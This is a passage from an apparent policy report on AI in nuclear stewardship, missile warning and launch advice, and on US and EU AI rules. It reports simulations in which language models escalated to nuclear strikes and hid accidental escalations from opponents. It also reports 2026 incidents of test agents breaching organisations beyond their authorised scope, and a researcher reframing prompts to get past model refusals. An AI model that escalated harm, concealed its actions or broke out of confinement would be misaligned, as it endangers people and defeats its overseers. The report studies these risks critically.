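A fast search also tends to select designs whose margins are overestimated. Suppose a surrogate scores 1,000 candidate designs that all have a true margin of 3, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest-scoring design will typically appear to have a margin of nearly 8. Running the full simulation on that design would reveal the surrogate's error. But the simulation has errors too, and a search through thousands of designs will favour those whose margins it overestimates. Engineers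 can limit this by restricting the search to designs close to tested ones and by asking a second laboratory to assess the selected design with its own simulation.

### What new tests would add

A few more nuclear tests would add little to the sparse statistical evidence. Five successful tests of one warhead type would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Showing that it fails less than 2% of the time would take 149 tests without a failure. JASON concluded that the test record was too sparse for confident statistical conclusions and would remain so even if testing resumed. Most of the old tests also measured only overall results, such as the size of the explosion.

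The best technical argument for a test is that it could still reveal something the simulations omit. If experts were wrong about one test in fifty, as JASON guessed, ten new tests would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one surprise. The chance might be higher for an unfamiliar design, so the case for testing is stronger for new weapons than for existing ones.

US testing would also give other countries a reason to test. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists expected other countries to follow and use their tests to catch up with American knowledge. Supporters of testing can answer that others may have already started, since Williams cited State Department reporting that China has secretly conducted explosive tests. That affects the political case for US tests but not how much the laboratories would learn from them.

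On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was meant to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. It produced data for monitoring other countries' tests, not for judging American warheads. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* noted afterwards that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

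The laboratories may be able to get some new evidence from old tests. In 2005 JASON urged them to put past failures and surprises into a searchable database. Much of that record is still on paper and film, and the Department of Energy wants to use AI to extract the text and reconstruct the shapes of objects from drawings and images. Staff would have to mark every reconstructed value as an estimate, or a later model could include it as a measurement.

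Weapons laboratories may have records of past nuclear tests that they never used to adjust today's simulations. They could test AI systems against these real explosions by withholding the records from the systems and the people who run them, asking for predictions, and comparing those with what happened. This would not cover new designs or decades of ageing.

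## Nuclear warning, launch decisions and language-model advisers

A president who is told that enemy missiles are coming has only minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response. AI could help detect an attack or advise on the response. Researchers can study past false alarms from warning systems, but almost all the evidence on AI advice about nuclear weapons comes from simulations.

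### From the first signal to the president

Satellites would probably give the first sign of an attack. Their infrared sensors can detect the heat of a large missile within about a minute of launch. Ground radars can confirm the launch only some minutes later, when the missile has climbed above the horizon. Officers at the American warning centre in Colorado compare the two kinds of data and state how confident they are that the attack is real. If they can't rule out an attack, commanders hold a conference call, reach the president and describe the options. The president picks one and gives a code that confirms who is speaking, and the military sends the order to the launch crews.

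Suppose detection and assessment take 5 minutes, reaching and briefing the president another 5, and sending the order and launching 8. If an enemy missile flies for 30 minutes, the president has 12 minutes to decide. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, 3 minutes before the other steps could be completed even if the president took no time to decide. These durations are invented, but Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

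The deadline applies mainly to land-based missiles. The enemy knows where they are, which puts pressure on a president to launch them before an attack destroys them. Submarines at sea would very probably survive a first strike, so a president who waits for the first explosion can still retaliate.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off while officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly. None of the stations had detected a launch, and the officers dismissed the alarm within minutes.

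On 3 June 1980, displays at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed a few missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, other command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors had detected nothing. The cause was a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent messages between command posts. This equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The same fault caused another false warning three days later.

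The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to dismiss, because this time the false reading came from the sensor itself. The satellite system Oko indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, heard a siren and saw a large red screen flashing "launch" and "missile strike", according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). The system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

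Stanislav Petrov later spoke of a funny feeling in his gut, but he also had reasons to think the alarm was false. A country that starts a nuclear war is unlikely to do so with five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked but the computers that processed their data failed, so officers could find the error by checking the raw data. An AI system that read only the processed messages could not have done this. In 1983 the raw data was also misleading, and Petrov needed a different type of sensor and some knowledge of how wars start to recognize the alarm as false.

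Horowitz and colleagues argue that the wording of the alert made Petrov's job harder. The satellite had measured a flash, but the display reported a "missile strike". If it had reported only a flash, Petrov would have been left to decide what the flash meant. Plainer wording requires the officer to interpret the data under time pressure, but that is probably better than having to dispute a conclusion flashing in red on the screen.

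These stories may make doubt seem wiser than it is, because an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking would have the same perfect record as those who checked.

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, and that an attack comes on average on one day in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would give about 100 false alarms and about one true alarm, so the chance that any one alarm is true is about 1%.

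Nobody knows the real base rate of nuclear missile attacks. No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles in the roughly 24,500 days since the first intercontinental missiles entered service. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one attack every 8,200 days. Even at that rate, only 11% of alarms would be true.

But the chance of an attack varies from day to day, and that variation matters more than the average. If war is close enough that the chance of an attack today is 1%, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being true. The officer's opinion of the political situation then counts for more than the sensor's data. A crisis may also cause more false alarms, since both sides move forces, hold exercises and jam each other's signals. If false alarms become ten times as common, the chance that the alarm is true falls from 91% to 50%.

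| Situation | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|
| Ordinary times, one sensor | 1% |
| Highest base rate consistent with the record, one sensor | 11% |
| Crisis with a 1% chance of attack today, one sensor | 91% |
| The same crisis, with ten times as many false alarms | 50% |
| Ordinary times, two independent sensors that both raise the alarm | 91% |
| Ordinary times, two sensors that share the cause of a tenth of their false alarms | 9% |

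The last two rows show why it helps warning centres to have both satellites and radars. If two sensors fail independently, both give a false alarm on only one day in a million. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite but doesn't affect a radar. However, waiting for both sensors to detect an attack means missing about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

Shared software removes most of this benefit. In the last row, one false alarm in ten comes from a program that handles data from both sensors, such as the one that displayed the training exercise in 1979. Joint false alarms are then about 100 times as common as with independent sensors, and the chance that a joint alarm is true drops from 91% to 9%. An AI system that combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment is shared software of this kind. It could still be useful, as long as officers can also view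 each sensor's data without going through it. Two AI systems trained on the same simulated attacks would not be independent either.

Even a 91% chance of an attack does not by itself justify a launch. The threshold C/L applies only if acting prevents the loss. Launching would save the land-based missiles from being destroyed unused, but it would not stop the incoming warheads. If submarines can retaliate later, a president gives up fairly little by waiting, whereas launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war.

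### VRYAN and the trouble with a clean record

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union also tried to predict an attack before any missile left the ground. Its leaders had the KGB, their intelligence service, develop a computer program called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Horowitz and colleagues describe how the program compared the two sides' military strength and was meant to warn Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States gaining a decisive advantage.

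The program depended on reports from intelligence officers, who knew that their leaders suspected the Americans of planning a first strike and tended to send information that fitted this view. The program's results then reinforced the leaders' fears. Many of these leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more likely to trust a number than an analyst's opinion. Tension peaked in November 1983, when NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer. Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces in case the exercise was cover for a real attack.

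Biased collection can mislead a model that makes no errors of its own. Suppose officers notice 1,000 signs of American intentions, half of them alarming and half reassuring. They report all 500 alarming signs but only one in five of the reassuring ones. The program receives 600 reports, of which 83% are alarming. If officers noticed ten times as many signs and reported them in the same way, the alarming share would still be 83%, with a narrower margin of error. A modern AI system could read far more reports than VRYAN but would have the same problem.

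A good peacetime record would not show that such a system works, either. A program that correctly indicates "no attack" every day for ten years has been right about 3,650 times in a row, but a broken switch that always indicates "no attack" would have the same record. Horowitz and colleagues argue that leaders can't know how far to trust a warning system in a crisis, because nobody has data on how it performs in one. Its peacetime accuracy may also persuade them to trust it too much.

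They add that developers have no examples of what precedes a nuclear first strike. People writing rules for such a system would have to guess at the signs, and a machine-learning system has no cases to learn from, so at best it could flag behaviour as unusual. Some signs are ambiguous however much data there is. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch quickly because it expects to be attacked.

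Peacetime records and exercises are still useful, but they can't measure how often the system is right when two nuclear powers are close to war, which is the figure a president would most want.

### Language models as leaders in a simulated crisis

Language models pose a different problem because they can recommend a response as well as report a threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes the most detailed recent experiment. Payne had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

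The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a much larger army. In each turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
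4. It chose what it would actually do, which could be different.

The models on both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one, to represent an accident. Only the model whose action was replaced was informed that it was an accident.

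Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
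| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did so, and its opponents learned to push it back. With a deadline, it behaved the same way for much of the game, then escalated sharply near the end. It crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it described a nuclear strike as extremely dangerous but argued that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

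Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to a similar level in both types of game. At low levels of conflict it did what it announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels its actions usually went further than its announcements. It never began an all-out nuclear war. Gemini 3 Flash was the least predictable and the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made its chosen action more extreme.

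No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and strikes, the opponent reduced its own escalation only 25% of the time. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, but no model ever disclosed to its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering this.

### What the 95% figure counts

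Reports of the experiment often mention that 95% of the games involved some kind of nuclear action, but Payne gives this figure for two different things. In one passage, both sides used nuclear signalling, meaning threats, alerts and similar steps, in 95% of games. In another, tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for military targets, were used in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) repeats both claims on one page, the first in its own account and the second in a quotation from Payne.

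Both claims can be true, because 20 of 21 games is 95%. According to the table for each model, only one side in one game never used nuclear signalling, so both sides used it in the other 20. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, neither side went beyond signalling, so at least one side crossed the threshold for nuclear use in up to 20 games.

The figure for nuclear use is probably too high, though. Payne gave every action a score that the models couldn't see, and counted scores of 450 or more as tactical use. But two of the actions above 450 are only threats to attack cities. He mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games that ended without any nuclear strike, the true number would be 17 games, or 81%. Some of the strikes may also have been accidents, since Payne's counts include the two all-out attacks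 that GPT-5.2 did not choose.

When each game's two sides are counted separately, about 32 of the 42 sides (76%) crossed the threshold, according to Payne's table. Overall, both sides made nuclear threats in nearly every game, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in most games, perhaps nearly all.

### How far to trust the simulation

The win rates come from very few games. If deadlines made no difference, a shift as large as either GPT-5.2's or Claude Sonnet 4's would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two shifts are also not independent, because much of both comes from the games the two models played against each other. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of those games without a deadline and lost all three with one.

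The games with and without deadlines also used different scenarios. Those without a deadline concerned alliances and rising powers. In several of those with a deadline, the model was told that its country or government faced destruction, and in one it was told that success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent was ready. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but thinks the deadline is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. To separate the two effects, he would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

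The rules rewarded escalation as well. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference. Threats to attack cities counted for less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. A model that never made concessions may therefore have been responding to the results it saw. Under these rules, a rise in the win rate from 0% to 75% does not show better judgement, because winning a border dispute with nuclear strikes is not a good outcome for a government by any ordinary standard.

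Payne's experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more cautious under the same rules. The models also played leaders who wanted to win, whereas an agency would use a model to advise a person. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested. Despite these limits, the experiment gives reason for caution about testing, because a model that looks restrained in one set of scenarios may behave very differently when the deadline or the story changes.

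### Language models as advisers

Two studies from 2024 raised similar concerns about language models that are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' answers. Unlike Payne's study, this one included a human comparison, but it gave the players no nuclear options.

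A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), comes closer to the adviser's role because eight models had to recommend a course of action to a named country. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

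In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend either no escalation or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

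That figure is much lower than Payne's 95%, but the two measure different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing in each turn. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. Repetition therefore explains part of the difference, and the rewards for escalation may explain much of the rest. An agency that tests an adviser with single questions could badly underestimate how likely it is to recommend a nuclear strike at some point in a crisis lasting several days.

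Officials may be more worried by how often the models changed their advice. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added a statement that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible.

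Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice to different countries may be reasonable, and that their questions have no correct answers. A low rate of nuclear recommendations therefore does not measure safety, since a model that never recommended a threat might give poor advice on deterrence. Inconsistency is easier to judge. If a model changes its recommendation when asked the same question again, an official learns that the first one had little basis, though five identical answers may all contain the same mistake.

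The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. The country's opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages and three situations. When the country was certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, the rates were 93% in English and 17% in Japanese.

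In another experiment, Touchent kept the English prompt but told the model to reason in Japanese, which cut the launch rate from 93% to 37%. He suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many words for the victims of the bomb, brings human suffering into the model's reasoning. That is plausible but unproven. In the same experiment, telling the model to do all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. Most staff would consider that instruction harmless, but it had a larger effect than many deliberate attempts to influence a model.

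Switching languages is no safeguard. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched more often in French and Portuguese than in English when the strike was unnecessary, and GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and situation. But in Payne's games, GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. The results may differ because, in Touchent's scenario, the opponent couldn't strike back, the model was told to win, and the round was the last one.

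Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the winning move, and he presented it as an academic exercise because some models refused to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons. His launch rates therefore don't estimate what a model would advise in a real crisis, but they show that an agency would have to test an adviser with the exact instructions, language and wording its staff would use, and repeat the test whenever any of these changed. Two allied governments could also ask the same model about the same crisis in their own languages and receive opposite advice.

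### Would AI give a president more time?

The strongest case for AI in nuclear command is that it could give people more time to think. Software can combine sensor data faster than officers can, carry orders over damaged networks and identify an innocent explanation for an alarm. If it cut detection and assessment from five minutes to two, the president in the earlier example would have 15 minutes instead of 12. AI could also help analysts follow an opponent's forces day by day, and Horowitz and colleagues note that evidence of normal activity could reassure leaders that no attack is coming.

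Automation can relieve the pressure to launch early. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, which leaders could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the military command stayed out of contact for a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter would pass the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. It was meant to assure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow even if they died, so that they did not have to act on an uncertain warning. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. It would also have left the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a few junior officers with little information.

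The opposing argument is that governments will use the time AI saves to respond sooner instead of taking longer to decide. If both sides can assess an attack in two minutes, commanders may plan to respond faster than before because they fear that the other side will. Faster systems also have fewer steps at which somebody could notice a mistake. Finally, AI may help to find mobile missile launchers or submarines, and a country that feared losing them would have more reason to launch on warning, however good its own sensors were.

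Which case is right probably depends on how safe from attack each country believes its weapons are. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer risks with automation. In 2019 they reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, and that China was investing in AI partly to detect attacks faster. A system tuned to miss almost no attacks will raise more false alarms, and officers will have to resolve them in the time left.

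Advice from a language model is more likely to use up time than to save it. The president or an aide has to read it, ask what it is based on and compare it with other advice. If that takes four minutes, it takes longer than the three minutes saved by faster assessment. A president who skips the checking saves time but relies on advice that may change with the wording of the question. The automation-bias experiments suggest that people in a hurry might check less.

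Language models could be more useful before a crisis than during one. Staff could use them to search records of old false alarms for similar causes, write unfamiliar scenarios for exercises or draft arguments against a war plan. Experts would have weeks to discard the bad suggestions, though they would still need to watch for scenarios that all reflect the same assumptions, as VRYAN's reports did.

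### What the pledges on human control cover

By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that people would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, which leaves Israel and North Korea.

The American commitment exists in more than one version. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy that covers only what happens after a president decides to use nuclear weapons: AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out that decision. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration went further and promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. A later administration can replace such a review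 without congressional approval.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had jointly affirmed this, but they did not agree on any definitions, inspections or penalties. In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command and control, without the support of the United States or Russia.

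These commitments do not settle what counts as human control, which, as defined earlier, requires authority, information and time to refuse. They deal mainly with authority. A president with sole authority to order a launch would satisfy most of them, even if he or she had three minutes to decide and saw only an AI system's summary. Perimeter would arguably have satisfied some of them, since officers in the bunker took the last step. The Patriot air-defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 would arguably have done so too, since they had the final say on whether to fire. But Horowitz and colleagues quote army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

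The pledges also leave open where the decision begins. If an AI system filters the satellite data, estimates the chance that an attack is real and drafts three options, it has shaped the decision before the president makes it. A government could ban AI from all of these tasks, but it would lose AI's help with false alarms and damaged communications. A narrower rule would let AI sort and display data, but require that officers can see each sensor's own readings and that a named person checks every estimate or recommendation against those readings before it reaches the president. This rule would have helped in 1979 and 1980, when the raw data was right, but in 1983 officers would also have needed a second kind of sensor.

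Other countries would find any such rule hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they can't tell from outside how a warning centre's software produced an estimate, and its owner could change it after the inspectors left.

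## Approving, rehearsing and reviewing the use of AI

An officer with ten minutes to judge an alarm has no time to check whether the AI system behind it was fit to use, so somebody has to settle that beforehand. For most US agencies, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memorandum in April 2025. Agencies were still applying M-25-21 in August 2026.

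### When the strict rules apply

The strict rules cover "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, among other things. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it plays that role in emergency services or in safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. Advice on oil releases is not among the uses presumed to be high-impact, but the oil reserve is arguably a strategic asset, so DOE would have to decide whether the definition applies.

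An agency can't avoid the rules just by putting a person in charge of the decision. It is harder to say when an AI output becomes a "principal basis" for that decision, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did so for federal hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM generally doesn't consider the AI a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the result. If officials approve the output without looking at the underlying record, the use is high-impact.

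OPM was trying to make AI easier to use, and a hiring official can reread a CV. The same test would be much stricter in an emergency. A grid operator with four minutes to act can't review the data behind a forecast of collapse, so the forecast would be a principal basis for cutting power. Because an adviser with two days could review the data, the same tool could be high-impact in the control room but not in a minister's office. An agency that has approved a tool for slow decisions should therefore assess it again before anyone uses it for fast ones.

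OMB requires seven practices for high-impact AI. The last column of the table shows how they apply to rare emergencies, based on the earlier evidence on testing and human control.

| Practice | What OMB requires | What a rare emergency would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Tests on whole events left out of training |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, costs, a reviewer from outside the development team, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk | The number of independent test cases and the upper bound on the failure rate |
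| Monitoring | Checks for changes in the model, its data or its use | An alert when conditions leave the tested range |
| Training | Periodic training on the particular system | Practice with some wrong suggestions |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | A default action if the model abstains or nobody decides in time |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people affected, when appropriate | A way to correct the list of critical customers before a blackout |
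| Feedback | A channel for users and the public, where appropriate | Reports from operators at the end of each shift |

None of these steps sets a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test cases, so an agency could complete them all for a model tested on six oil releases, as long as someone accepted the risk in writing.

An agency without access to a supplier's model is allowed to send the supplier test data and get the results back, but this is a bad idea when events are rare. If the agency has records of only 28 storms, the supplier could train the next version of its model on all of them. OMB separately advises agencies to check that suppliers aren't training on test data. The agency would be better protected if it ran the test itself and didn't give the supplier the outcomes.

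### Waivers and exemptions

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

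In an emergency, an agency may well seek a waiver on the grounds that a safeguard impedes critical operations. But a waiver requires a written risk assessment of the specific system, which nobody can do properly in ten minutes. An agency that expects to need a waiver should therefore ask for it beforehand.

Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum does not cover research unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for agency use. Many Genesis Mission projects probably count as research for now. In a crisis, staff may start to rely on a research tool because it is the best one available, before anyone has approved it for that use.

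M-25-21 also excludes AI in national security systems, roughly those that handle classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons. Missile warning and much of the weapons laboratories' work instead come under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 and addressed to the energy secretary among others. *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster while making sure that systems are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability.

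The administration argues that earlier rules slowed useful work. According to the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Biden's national security memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, as a burden of "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, disagrees. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the new memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

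Policy has changed less on the civilian side, as the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* suggests. The Biden-era memorandum also required risk assessments and safeguards and had a waiver process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*.

### How the European Union treats the grid

M-25-21 binds federal agencies but not ERCOT or private utilities, for which NERC's guidance on AI is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds companies as well as public bodies. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Operators must keep the system's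 logs for at least six months.

The law doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Oil is not on its list of supplies, and a forecast that informs a minister may not count as a safety component. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, so AI on the grid generally falls under the earlier one.

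### DOE's strategy and its inventory

In its AI strategy of October 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) goes further than OMB in one useful respect, by promising to judge whether a use is high-impact partly by the consequences of failure and to give extra scrutiny to projects that could end in catastrophe. It also promises human oversight and fail-safes for high-impact uses, standard evaluation methods, and a precise definition of the research exemption. DOE also wants to replace case-by-case reviews with blanket approval for cloud services it has already vetted. Blanket approval can work for the security of a cloud service, but it can't establish whether a model running on the service is accurate.

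DOE's public inventory of AI uses gives some idea of how its practice has changed. The inventory listed 340 uses for 2025, up 330%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of that increase may come from a change in how uses are counted, as NASA said of its own much larger increase. Agencies also vary widely in how they disclose high-impact uses.

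One of DOE's entries concerns emergencies near nuclear weapons sites. Since January 2025 the department has used a text-processing tool from Dataminr to report incidents around NNSA and other DOE sites. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* found that the entry described the AI as replacing "a large team" and gave no information on how DOE manages the risks. The department did not reply to FedScoop's questions before publication.

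The team mentioned in the entry would have done "coding and development", so DOE may have avoided hiring programmers rather than replaced emergency staff. Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, read it that way and thought the system was meant to augment human expertise, but he warned against depending on such a tool before anyone has shown that it works. Dia Adams of The AI Table, a think tank in Washington, was more worried about unclear decisions and weakened oversight, and called for audit trails and tests under rare conditions. The missing information doesn't prove that DOE broke a rule, since agencies had until April 2026 to document the seven practices and DOE apparently published the inventory before then.

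Adams's point about rare conditions matters most for incidents that the tool misses. Staff can telephone the site to check an alert, but when the tool misses an incident, they have no alert to check. The department could find out how often this happens by comparing the alerts with the sites' own incident logs every month, since small incidents are common enough to count. If the tool missed many fires or road closures, nobody should rely on it to catch more serious incidents.

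### Advisers that read and agents that act

The same model can be much more dangerous if it has permission to act. A read-only adviser takes in data and returns an answer, so its mistakes do harm only when a person acts on them. An agent can also use tools to run programs, send messages or, if somebody connects it to the control system, open a circuit breaker. Its mistakes may do harm before a person notices them.

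In 2026 some AI agents exceeded their authorised scope. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

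Those agents had been given hacking tasks, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent that schedules power plants would misbehave. But their developers had meant to confine them and failed. An agency should not rely on written instructions, or on a supplier's assurance of isolation, to keep an agent within its limits. It can withhold the passwords and connections the agent would need to exceed them. On a grid, engineers can install a one-way link that sends readings to the AI system but physically blocks commands from coming back.

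An AI adviser behind such a link can still mislead people. If it reads public posts, somebody can fool it by posting about an explosion that never happened. If it reads secret documents and can also search the internet, it can leak their contents in its search terms. Removing its ability to act limits the damage from these problems but doesn't solve them.

Sometimes nobody has time to approve an action. OMB accepts that an AI safety mechanism may have to act automatically to prevent harm, but the agency using it must still decide who oversees it and who is accountable. Connecting shunt reactors in Spain during the last minute before the blackout would have been such a case. An agency could allow a system to connect equipment from a fixed list, up to a set amount, in ways operators can reverse. For a task that narrow, though, an ordinary voltage relay might work just as well and be much easier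 to test.

Agencies also have to control who can change the system. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval. An energy agency has a similar reason to freeze the version it tested, because a supplier's update could make the test results worthless. But a frozen model keeps its faults, including any that the supplier discovers later, so someone at the agency needs the authority to approve an urgent fix or switch the system off at any hour.

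### Rehearsing with the AI wrong, missing or late

The DECIDE workshop of March 2025 backed an existing plan for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would hold computing power, data and experts ready for national emergencies. The plan grew out of a consortium that gave researchers access to supercomputers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants thought the reserve would need exercises about twice a year, standing teams to write the scenarios, and several months of analysis after each exercise. The exercises would show, among other things, whether the right models were in the right place and whether staff could get an answer in the time available, which might be 10 minutes or three months.

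Many participants worked for laboratories, universities and computing companies that might benefit from such a reserve, so their support is weak evidence that the country needs one. The case for exercises is stronger and doesn't depend on the reserve, because an agency can rehearse with the computers it already has.

Most rehearsals of a new tool show it working. A rehearsal is more useful if it includes the four conditions below, in an order the staff don't know.

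| Condition | What the organisers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Let the tool run normally | How often staff reject a good suggestion |
| AI wrong | Plant a plausible but mistaken suggestion | How often staff catch it, and how |
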